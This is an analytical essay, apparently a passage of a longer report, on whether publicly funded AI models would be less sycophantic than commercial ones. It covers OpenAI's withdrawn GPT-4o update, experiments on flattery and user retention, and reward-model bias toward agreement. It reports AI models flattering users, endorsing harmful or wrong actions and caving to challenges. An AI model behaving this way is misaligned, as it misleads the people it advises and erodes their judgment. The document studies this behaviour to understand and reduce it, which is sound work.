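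Schneier writes that nothing about chatbots makes them sycophantic and that flattery is a design decision, which he attributes to profit. Training a model on people's approval is also a design decision, but a developer may choose it because it is cheap and well understood and improves the model in other ways. A public university could choose it for the same reasons, so flattery could result from a design decision, as Schneier says, without a profit motive.

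### The four premises

The incentive argument holds that a publicly funded model will flatter less because its developer does not profit from pleasing users. None of these writers sets it out in full. It needs four premises:

1. Flattery pays commercial developers.
2. That reward reaches the model's training or the choice of which version to release.
3. A publicly funded developer faces no similar pressure.
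4. No other source of flattery is strong enough to replace the commercial one.

The premises are easier to picture with human advisers. Suppose the would-be caterer, whose plan loses €1 on every lunch, takes it to a broker who earns a commission if she borrows money to start the business. His firm also promotes the brokers who arrange the most loans. Her town has a free advice office, whose salaried staff earn the same whether or not she goes ahead. She would be sensible to trust the office more.

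Suppose that clients fill in a satisfaction form after each visit, and the office uses the forms to decide which advisers to keep. Over the years, it will tend to lose the advisers who give bad news. Nobody wants to make money from the caterer, but she may still be told that her plan is bold. Or suppose that the office has no forms, but the town council closes offices with too few visitors. The manager then has a reason to keep clients happy, much like a shopkeeper's. The satisfaction form would be a problem for premise 4, and the threat of closure for premise 3.

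The premise that flattery pays is not obvious, because flattery may also drive customers away. A user may enjoy hearing a business plan praised, then leave when the plan fails. A company that sells an assistant to accountants may lose customers if the assistant approves their errors. Premise 1 requires that flattery raises revenue on balance, or that the company believes it does, since a mistaken belief can shape a product as much as a correct one.

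Even if flattery is profitable, the profit motive can affect an answer only through the developer's choices, such as what to train on or which version to release. Premise 2 can therefore be true even if nobody at the company wants flattery, because a team might release whichever version brings more people back, and flattery might be one reason they return. The premise could also fail at a company with a strong retention incentive, if the people who train the model never see the retention figures or are free to ignore them. Schneier and Sanders's 2023 objection to buying companies' models is relevant because a government that pays for access to a finished model changes who pays but not how the model was trained.

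Premise 3 is about pressure in general, so it requires more than a lack of subscriptions. The proposals themselves give reasons for caution. Vincent and colleagues think perhaps the biggest risk for public AI is that it will become irrelevant unless it is good, or at least competitive with private options. The Network and the 2026 nationalisation plan both allow for charging users. A public developer with a fixed budget may care less about its number of users than a company does, but it will still care if ministers treat that number as evidence of success.

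Sanders and Schneier hope that a public option will improve private AI by setting a baseline that companies must meet or exceed to win business. That is plausible for price, and perhaps for privacy, which a customer can look for before choosing a service. Candour is harder to compete on. If people cannot tell flattering answers from balanced ones and trust the flattering ones more, a frank public model may put little pressure on its rivals and may even lose users to them.

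The argument's greatest difficulty is that the most natural support for premise 1 counts against premise 4. Flattery can make a company money because people like it and come back for more. For the same reason, people may favor flattering answers when a university asks them which of two answers is better. A supporter of the argument can reply that retention and ratings measure different things, that raters have instructions and no personal stake, and that careful raters can learn to prefer corrections. This reply is reasonable, but it means that the outcome depends on how the university collects and uses its ratings, and public funding does not determine that. A model can also learn flattery without ratings, from its training text or from another model's answers.

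### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The weak conclusion, that public funding removes one pressure towards flattery, needs the first three premises. If flattery were not profitable, or if the reward never reached the model, there would be no commercial pressure to remove. If a public developer faced a similar pressure, public funding would only replace one pressure with another. The weak conclusion does not need premise 4, because public funding can remove one cause of flattery even if several others remain.

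The strong conclusion, that flattery disappears, requires all four premises, with the last made stricter. The other sources must be too weak to produce any noticeable flattery, not just too weak to replace the commercial one completely.

Many people who find the incentive argument persuasive probably want a conclusion between the two, that a public model will flatter less than a commercial one. This conclusion needs premise 4 as it stands. Other sources may produce some flattery, but once the commercial pressure is gone, flattery from those sources must not increase enough to replace what that pressure produced.

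The formula for how training changes a model's answers shows how much these conclusions can differ. In the earlier invented example, raters preferred the encouraging reply in 60 percent of comparisons, and training with β at 5 raised its share from 20 to about 65 percent. Suppose a company also tells its raters to favour engaging answers, and they choose the encouraging reply 65 percent of the time. That reply's advantage in the reward model grows from about 0.4 to about 0.62 points, and the same training raises its share to about 85 percent instead of 65.

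| Invented case | How often raters choose the encouraging reply | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Company that asks raters to favour engaging answers | 65% | 85% |
| Public developer without that instruction | 60% | 65% |
| Public developer whose raters lean more towards encouragement | 65% | 85% |
| Raters with no preference between the replies | 50% | 20% |
| Raters who usually prefer the candid reply | 40% | 3% |

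If a public developer drops the company's instruction and changes nothing else, the share of encouraging replies falls from 85 to 65 percent. The weak conclusion is therefore true in this case, and the improvement is worth having. But the strong conclusion is false, because about two times out of three the caterer would still hear that her losing plan is good.

The third row shows how the middle conclusion can also fail. Perhaps the public developer cannot afford trained raters and relies on votes from website visitors, who choose the encouraging reply 65 percent of the time because they enjoy it. The model then flatters as much as the company's did, even without the commercial pressure.

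If raters had no preference, the model would still give the encouraging reply 20 percent of the time, as it did before this stage of training. The share approaches zero only when raters usually prefer the candid reply. Getting to that point would require choosing different raters, giving them better instructions or replacing their judgments with another signal. A public developer may be freer to do this than a company that fears losing subscribers, but the caterer benefits only if the developer uses that freedom.

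## How commercial pressure reaches an assistant's answers

The incentive argument starts with two claims: that flattery earns companies money, and that this money influences how they train a model or which version they release. Developers keep most of these decisions private, but OpenAI published two accounts of how it released an unusually flattering update to ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew it a few days later.

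### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI offered the model GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people then used each week. OpenAI had been adjusting the model's personality every few months, and it began to release a new version on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

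During training, OpenAI scores a model's practice answers with several weighted reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had looked good individually, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

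This can happen even if nobody changes the main signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a candid reply to the would-be caterer 0.5 points above an encouraging one, while the thumbs signal scores the encouraging reply 1 point higher. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the candid reply leads by 0.2 points overall. If its weight falls to 60 percent, the encouraging reply leads by 0.1 points, and training starts to push the model towards it. The thumbs signal may still improve most other answers, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

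OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model with each change removed separately, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but some of them were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no test for flattery among its release checks, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and the Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI decided to release the version because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later described this as the wrong call.

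OpenAI completed the release by Friday. It watched early reactions over the weekend and by Sunday concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. The company promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its second account, it added that it would test for flattery before each release, and that bad behaviour could now block a release even when the A/B test results looked good.

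### How much of the episode was commercial

Neither account mentions revenue, which proves little because a company has no reason to volunteer that it released a flattering model to make money. The measurements OpenAI describes are more informative. Its A/B tests compare versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between two answers, and what it calls usage patterns. Usage patterns come closest to measuring retention, but OpenAI doesn't explain how much weight it gave them in April.

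A public service with a thumbs-up button would collect the same clicks, and if its developers gave them the same weight in training, they would probably get much the same model. A university that ran an A/B test of two versions of an assistant with a few thousand citizens would probably also find that they preferred the more agreeable one, and its expert testers would find it just as hard to object on the basis of a feeling.

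If commercial pressure played a part in the episode, it influenced OpenAI's decisions about how to use user feedback. OpenAI competes for users, which could explain why it wanted to train on their clicks and why it trusted their reactions over its testers' doubts. But it may also have done so because it thought users were good judges of a product built for them. A public health service might reason the same way about patients, and it would face criticism if it overruled favourable patient ratings because a few employees felt uneasy. The episode is therefore good evidence that user approval can influence how a model is trained and whether it is released, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI was acting for revenue.

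OpenAI's promised remedy is also ambiguous. "Long-term satisfaction" could mean that people are glad, months later, that they took the advice, or that they are still using ChatGPT, which a developer can observe much more easily. A company that replaced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a measure of continued use would be moving closer to the retention incentive. User feedback also helped end the episode, since it was among the signals OpenAI was watching that weekend. Comments from people who have used a product for two days may be a better guide than a click on a single answer.

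### Memory and personalisation

An assistant with memory stores details from earlier conversations and supplies them to the model when the user begins a new one. If the caterer once mentioned that she has wanted her own business since she was a girl, the assistant can appeal to that dream to encourage her. It can also use memory to be candid, perhaps by reminding her that she has only six months of savings. OpenAI found that memory made flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

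Companies have a commercial reason to give an assistant memory. A customer whose assistant knows her history would have to start again with a rival, so she is less likely to leave. If memory also makes the assistant more flattering, the pursuit of revenue will have contributed to flattery without anyone intending it. A public developer may add memory too, because people find it tiresome to repeat themselves.

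After the April episode, OpenAI promised users more control, including a choice of several default personalities. This would help people who want blunt advice more than people who need it but don't want it.

### Subscriptions and advertising

Advertising in ChatGPT began in February 2026, so it cannot explain the GPT-4o update ten months earlier. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and described an advertising-supported free tier for a service with more than a billion weekly users. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* later reported that ChatGPT had ads in 83 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August.

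In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue had risen from $2 billion to $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That pace may not last beyond the holidays, and even a full year of it would come to less than a tenth of the roughly $35 billion OpenAI expects to earn from all sources in 2026. Most of the company's income still comes from subscriptions, business customers and developers who pay by usage.

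These sources of income give companies different incentives. A subscriber on a flat fee costs more to serve the more she asks, so the company gains from her renewal, not from longer conversations. Advertisers pay for attention, and a longer conversation has more places for advertisements. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model infers a user's intent over several turns of conversation before advertisers bid for the space.

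Advertising could make flattery profitable in another way. A woman who has just heard that her catering plan is bold is a good prospect for a company that sells ovens. If the assistant tells her she will lose €1 on every lunch, she may buy nothing. A team that compared two versions of the model by advertising revenue and released the one that earned more could therefore end up choosing the more flattering one. This is conjecture, and nobody seems to have shown that ChatGPT's answers became more flattering in countries where it began showing ads.

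Researchers who blame business models for flattery also reason mostly from incentives. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward more interaction even when the user would be better off with less. They want companies to offer an optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. They also give an explanation that does not depend on money. Developers tend to train on approval because it arrives immediately and in large quantities, while the results of advice appear weeks later, if anyone records them at all.

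In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) list commercial incentives and badly chosen training objectives as separate possible causes of harm from companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Their example of a bad objective is XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers openly optimised it for engagement. Knox and colleagues present all these causal links as hypotheses for others to test.

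### Evidence that flattery brings people back

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) provides the best support for the first premise of the incentive argument, that flattery is profitable. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. Four were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

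Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them. They also gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. When the models took a clear position, they endorsed the act 47 percent of the time. All 11 models came from companies, so we cannot tell from these results whether a publicly funded model would have done better.

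Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit quarrels in which the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct. One of these experiments varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds.

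The table gives the estimated effect of approval, in points on a seven-point scale. Willingness to repair combines apologising, trying to make things better and changing one's own behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of using it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
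| Imagined quarrel, supposed author varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, the chatbot's approval reduced participants' willingness to repair the conflict by about 10 percent and raised their stated likelihood of using the chatbot again by 13 percent. Participants also trusted the approving chatbot's competence and integrity more. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 percent of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had not. The effect on people's judgment was no weaker when the reply had a machine-like tone or when they knew an AI had written it. Many participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair.

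These are large effects for a single conversation, and the last column would interest a company that wanted people to return. But it is easy to say that one would use a chatbot again. Participants did not pay for anything, and Cheng and colleagues did not track whether they came back.

The live chat has a further problem as evidence about flattery. According to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the user described. No forum had judged these conflicts. Some participants had presumably behaved quite well and had good reason to dislike a chatbot that condemned them, so part of the 13 percent may reflect a dislike of unfair blame. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem because the forum had already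 found fault, and people preferred approval there too.

None of the experiments had a neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral replies as approval. But a developer rarely has to choose between approving of users and condemning them. It can also train a model to give warm but candid answers, and the experiments do not show how many people would return to such a model.

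Flattery could also affect retention more slowly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one lasting three weeks. If dealing with other people comes to feel like harder work, an assistant becomes more attractive by comparison, even if it hasn't improved. A company that tested each version for only a week could easily miss such an effect but would still benefit from it.

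### Evidence that more flattery does not sell

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), two economists at Carnegie Mellon University, reached more reassuring results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They asked 1,510 American adults to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest, and what someone's tax bill would be. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then made their final choice immediately. For others, they first talked for a few minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

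If flattery distorts decisions, talking to the chatbot should push people with opposite leanings further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with a regression:

$$\text{Choice} = \alpha + \beta_0\,\text{Up} + \beta_1\,(\text{Chat} \times \text{Up}) + \beta_2\,(\text{Chat} \times \text{Down}) + \varepsilon$$

"Up" and "Down" mark the two leanings, for example towards giving a stranger more or less. β₁ is the effect of the chat on people who lean up, and β₂ is its effect on people who lean down. The chat widens the gap between the two groups if β₁ − β₂ is positive. For the ordinary chatbot, β₁ was −0.113 and β₂ was 0.103 standard deviations, so the gap shrank by 0.216 standard deviations, or about a fifth of its size without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 percent expected the gap to grow.

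The ordinary chatbot did flatter users. About 62 percent of the points it raised supported the user's leaning, and its language was agreeable in all 30 tasks. But the other 38 percent apparently covered things people had overlooked, and people became more accurate on questions with a right answer. In the more flattering version, supporting points rose to 77 percent and the gap barely shrank. The extra flattery therefore cancelled most of the chat's moderating effect, but it did not leave people more extreme than if they had decided alone.

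The caterer might do better with such a chatbot than Cheng's results suggest, because it might mention, along with its compliments, that she loses €1 on every lunch. But few of the 30 tasks involved anyone's pride. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm when people's identity or self-image is at stake, as it was when Cheng's participants defended their own conduct. That may apply to the caterer too, because her plan involves a long-held ambition as well as simple arithmetic.

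The findings on demand matter more for the first premise than those on decisions. After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and chose whether to keep it or switch to a different one for a later conversation. The researchers carried out this choice for 1 percent of participants, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The more flattering version scored slightly lower for usefulness and enjoyment. People were also about 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, from an average of 65 percent, though this difference could be due to chance. Participants who used GPT-5.2 were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again than those who used the older GPT-4o. A company would apparently have gained more from improving the model than from making it more agreeable.

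Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for signs that companies compete through flattery. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Every model gave more points in favour of the user's leaning than against it, but about 65 percent were less one-sided than the experiment's ordinary chatbot. The first few models were somewhat less flattering than later ones. From 2024 onward, the upward trend was slight and could easily be chance. At that rate, models would take about ten years to become as flattering as the more flattering chatbot in the experiment.

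A steep rise would have been good evidence of commercial pressure, because competition between these companies intensified over the period. The lack of one is some evidence against it, but Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the amount of flattery that users like best. Revenue could then explain why models flatter as much as they do, even though it gives companies no reason to add more. On this explanation, the GPT-4o update overshot the amount users like.

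Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount of flattery with a larger amount. Neither team compared the usual amount with warm candour, so their experiments cannot settle whether a company would lose customers by being candid.

### Commercial reasons to be candid

Flattery can also cost a company money, most simply because it annoys people. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Many people found praise at the start of an answer irritating and wanted the model to get to the point. Some gave the same work to Claude or Gemini and received criticism where ChatGPT had offered praise. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup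 tested it with deliberately bad business ideas, and it supported them all.

Customers who spot flattery this easily can leave because of it. But Noshin and colleagues searched for words related to flattery, so they mostly found people who had noticed it. They also found people who welcomed affirmation, especially people who were isolated or coping with trauma. A company whose assistant flatters might therefore lose customers like the startup founder but keep lonelier ones.

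Businesses that buy assistants for their employees are probably the strongest commercial force for candour. The buyer is not the person being flattered, and an employer gains nothing when an assistant praises an analyst's faulty spreadsheet. Errors at work also tend to be discovered. Private advice lacks both safeguards, because the customer is usually the person being flattered, and nobody checks whether he should have apologised after a quarrel. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people were more eager to consult the chatbot on tasks with a right answer and less eager on moral ones. If customers in general behave this way, companies will earn more from accuracy on questions such as taxes than from honesty about personal disputes.

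Legal risk also gives companies a reason to care about personal advice. Cheng and colleagues cite reports that link flattering chatbots to self-harm and suicide, including one about a lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's death. Fortune (2026) reported that in the week Cheng's study appeared, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to children who used their services. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health. Those cases concerned social media, but a lawyer for an AI company would see the similarity. A claim over a suicide is much easier to bring than one over a failed business, though, so legal risk probably discourages the most dangerous flattery but not the everyday kind.

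Regulators could address everyday flattery. In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues described it as a distinct category of harm that no regulation yet covered, and they proposed that regulators require companies to test models for it before release. Such a rule would push against the incentive to retain users, and it would not require anyone to build a public model.

OpenAI had already learned from the public reaction to GPT-4o that too much flattery damages a company's reputation. A public adviser would lack some of this discipline because it has no business customers to complain and perhaps no rival its users can easily switch to. Removing the profit motive would therefore remove some reasons for candour as well as the reasons for flattery. The first premise is about the balance between these reasons, which probably differs between an assistant for accountants and a companion chatbot.

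### Separating revenue from approval

Nobody appears to have published a study that separates the effect of revenue on flattery from the effect of user approval. This is hard to do because a company that wants revenue usually trains its assistant on user approval, and people who approve of an answer often come back.

An experiment could test whether commercial pressure adds to the flattery that comes from seeking user approval. Researchers would train two versions of one model on the same preference data. They would choose one version's reward weights and final release based on how many users returned or paid, and the other's based on user approval alone. They would then ask both versions questions on which a good adviser ought to correct the user. If the first version flattered more, commercial pressure would have added to the effect of approval. If the two flattered equally, having no customers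 would do little to reduce flattery in a public developer's model trained on approval. Comparing both with a third version, rewarded in training for justified corrections, would show how much flattery they had in common.

Companies could learn from their own records by looking for releases where approval and retention diverged. Meta had such a release with its chat characters. A reward model trained on user traffic strongly preferred the twelfth version, but people engaged with it less deeply. Comparing flattery in that version and the previous one would have been a useful first test, though a single pair would prove little because the two versions differed in many other ways.

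OpenAI introduced advertising country by country, so outside researchers could also have put the same requests for advice to ChatGPT in each country before and after the advertising arrived. If flattery rose in each country only after advertising arrived there, the rise would be hard to explain by approval alone. But OpenAI may well use the same model everywhere, in which case any influence of advertising would appear in all countries at once, with the next release.

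## Whether approval judgments alone produce flattery

No experiment has separated the effect of revenue on flattery from that of approval, but researchers can study approval on its own because public datasets contain raters' choices. Crowdworkers earn nothing from subscriptions. If they still favour flattering answers, and training on their choices makes models flatter users, that would undermine premise 4 of the incentive argument, which holds that no other source of flattery is strong enough to replace the commercial one.

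### What raters rewarded in Anthropic's data

Most of the evidence that ratings cause flattery comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study. Sharma and colleagues first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all of them flattered users in ordinary tasks. For example, the assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 percent of questions when users challenged it. Developers had trained all five assistants partly on human feedback, so the researchers looked there for a cause.

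They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature counted:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The feature's weight is αᵢ, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. An answer that agrees with the user may also be friendlier or better written, and the regression helps separate the effects of these qualities, which counting wins would mix together.

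No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also helped an answer win. Between two answers that were otherwise alike, a crowdworker might therefore choose the agreeing one about 55 times in 100. The regression does not show how often that choice was a mistake, since the user's beliefs may be correct.

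Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote or generated three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user, selected from 4,096 attempts. The reward model scored the persuasive reply above the bare correction 95 percent of the time. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the persuasive reply was polished and the bare correction was curt. The explained correction usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 percent of the time.

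Crowdworkers behaved in much the same way. Five of them judged each pair without internet access, and they tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so they had no pride to protect. When they chose the wrong answer, it was probably because they could not tell that it was wrong. A public body that hired non-experts to rate medical or legal answers would have the same problem, however good its intentions.

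Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues had an earlier Claude model write up to 32 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the selected answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. But during its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly repeated users' mistakes and gave biased feedback. It already showed some flattery before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

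### When training increases flattery

Shapira and colleagues explain why optimisation can increase or reduce flattery. Their proof uses the formula for ideal training, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), where *r* is the answer's reward, and then divides by *Z* so that the trained probabilities add up to one. *Z* is the average of e^(βr) over the answers the starting model would give. For a single request that contains a false belief, let *g* equal 1 if an answer agrees with that belief and 0 if it does not.

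The trained model's rate of wrong agreement is the starting model's average of *g* × e^(βr), divided by *Z*. Subtracting the starting rate, which is the average of *g*, gives

$$\text{trained rate} - \text{starting rate} = \frac{E[g\,e^{\beta r}] - E[g]\,E[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\,e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

where E and Cov are averages and covariances over the starting model's answers. *Z* is always positive, so the covariance determines whether flattery rises or falls. It is positive if, among the answers the starting model already gives, the agreeing ones tend to have the larger values of e^(βr). When optimisation is weak, the change is roughly β times the covariance between *g* and the reward itself. Flattery then increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

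The change is also proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting model's rate of wrong agreement, so it is much larger for a model that wrongly agrees about half the time than for one that almost never does.

The reward gap comes only from raters' choices between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects him. When both answers agree with him, or both correct him, the rater's choice gives no information about whether agreement is better than correction, so it can't teach a reward model to favour either.

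### A small preference and a large effect

Suppose the would-be caterer insists that she can turn a €1 loss on each lunch into a profit by selling more lunches. The starting model agrees with her 30 percent of the time and corrects her otherwise. When raters compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they choose the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time, so the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

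To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the reward depends only on whether an answer agrees or corrects, so that a clumsy correction scores the same as a brilliant one. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by a single factor:

$$\frac{p_{\text{trained}}}{1 - p_{\text{trained}}} = \frac{0.30}{0.70} \times e^{0.20\,\beta}$$

The drift penalty is 1/β. If the penalty is 1, the odds of agreement rise from 0.43 to 0.52, and the trained model agrees about 34 percent of the time. If the penalty is 0.1, β is 10, the odds rise to about 3.2, and the model agrees about 76 percent of the time. The raters' preference was so slight that they might not have noticed it, yet with the lower penalty the caterer hears the wrong answer about three times out of four. The calculation has no term for revenue, so the result is the same for a company and a ministry.

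Strong optimisation can help in some cases that the simplifying assumption rules out. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine corrections in ten score 0, and the tenth is so clear and kind that it scores 3. Agreeing answers still have the higher average. With a drift penalty of 2, training raises wrong agreement from 30 to about 34 percent. Lowering the penalty to 0.5 makes training favour the rare excellent corrections, and wrong agreement falls to about 7 percent. A developer whose raters greatly admire a good correction might therefore do better by optimising harder.

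### Looking for the gap in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues looked for this reward gap in three openly available reward models, all trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and compared the two groups' average scores. The correcting answers scored higher on most questions, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent, where the reward models gave the wrong incentive.

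The gap also predicted the effect of optimisation. The researchers had a different model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, wrong agreement became more common where agreement had scored higher and less common where correction had. However, the team had produced the agreeing answers with instructions to be supportive and the correcting answers with instructions to be accurate, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style.

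In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that newer reward models are still biased towards agreeing with users. They examined five, including three from the Skywork series, one of which was used in training Apertus, and one from Ai2, the non-profit behind OLMo. They could reduce biases about the length of an answer or its expressions of doubt by removing a single direction from the model's internal representation. This did not work for flattery, probably because flattery depends on context.

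### Subtracting the reward for agreement

If the reward favours agreement by a known amount, a developer can subtract that amount. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward of an answer that endorses a false belief by

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average among its correcting answers. In the caterer's case λ is 0.20, exactly the reward gap, and after the correction the trained model agrees with her 30 percent of the time, as it did at the start. If training would not have increased flattery anyway, λ is zero and nothing changes.

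The correction stops training from adding flattery but does not remove flattery the model already had, a limit Shapira and colleagues chose deliberately. They prove that, among trained models that flatter no more than the starting model, theirs is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, so it should keep most of the other benefits of the ratings.

A developer would need to detect agreement reliably and know which of the user's beliefs were false. Both are difficult when the user only hints at a belief, and a strongly optimised model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues have not tried their correction in training, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which penalising agreement reduced flattery when a reward model picked the best of several answers.

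A company could use the same correction, but its approval scores would probably fall somewhat, and a team that has to defend those scores every quarter may be reluctant to accept that. A public developer might accept the drop more easily, which modestly supports the incentive argument.

### Evidence against a general taste for flattery

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often explain flattery as a product of RLHF. If that explanation is right, people should choose the more agreeable answer in most preference datasets, even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on choices made by crowdworkers for HH-RLHF, website visitors for Chatbot Arena and annotators for Community Alignment.

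The researchers scored each answer on their seven-step scale of agreement. The table gives the margin, in percentage points, between the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one. A positive margin means the more agreeable answer was preferred more often.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
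|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared where agreement was right, so that part was not a preference for flattery. The preferred answer was also less likely than the rejected one to dispute a valid claim in all three.

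The most striking result is that when a user's view of a quarrel or a moral question was wrong, voters in Chatbot Arena strongly favoured the more agreeable answer, while annotators in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Some categories of claim may contain little more than 100 comparisons, so the exact margins are uncertain. Even so, Bhattacharjee and colleagues have good grounds to reject the simple explanation that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them.

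### Why small margins can still matter

When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, the margins shrank to between 0.1 and 2.3 points. These margins look negligible partly because they include many ties, which cannot create a reward gap between agreement and correction.

In about 80 percent of Chatbot Arena comparisons, for instance, either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did. Only the preferred answer did so in 10.9 percent, and only the rejected answer did in 8.8 percent. So when the two answers differed in this respect, voters chose the one that agreed inappropriately about 55 percent of the time, the same figure as in the caterer example. The share was about 58 percent in HH-RLHF and 50 percent in Community Alignment.

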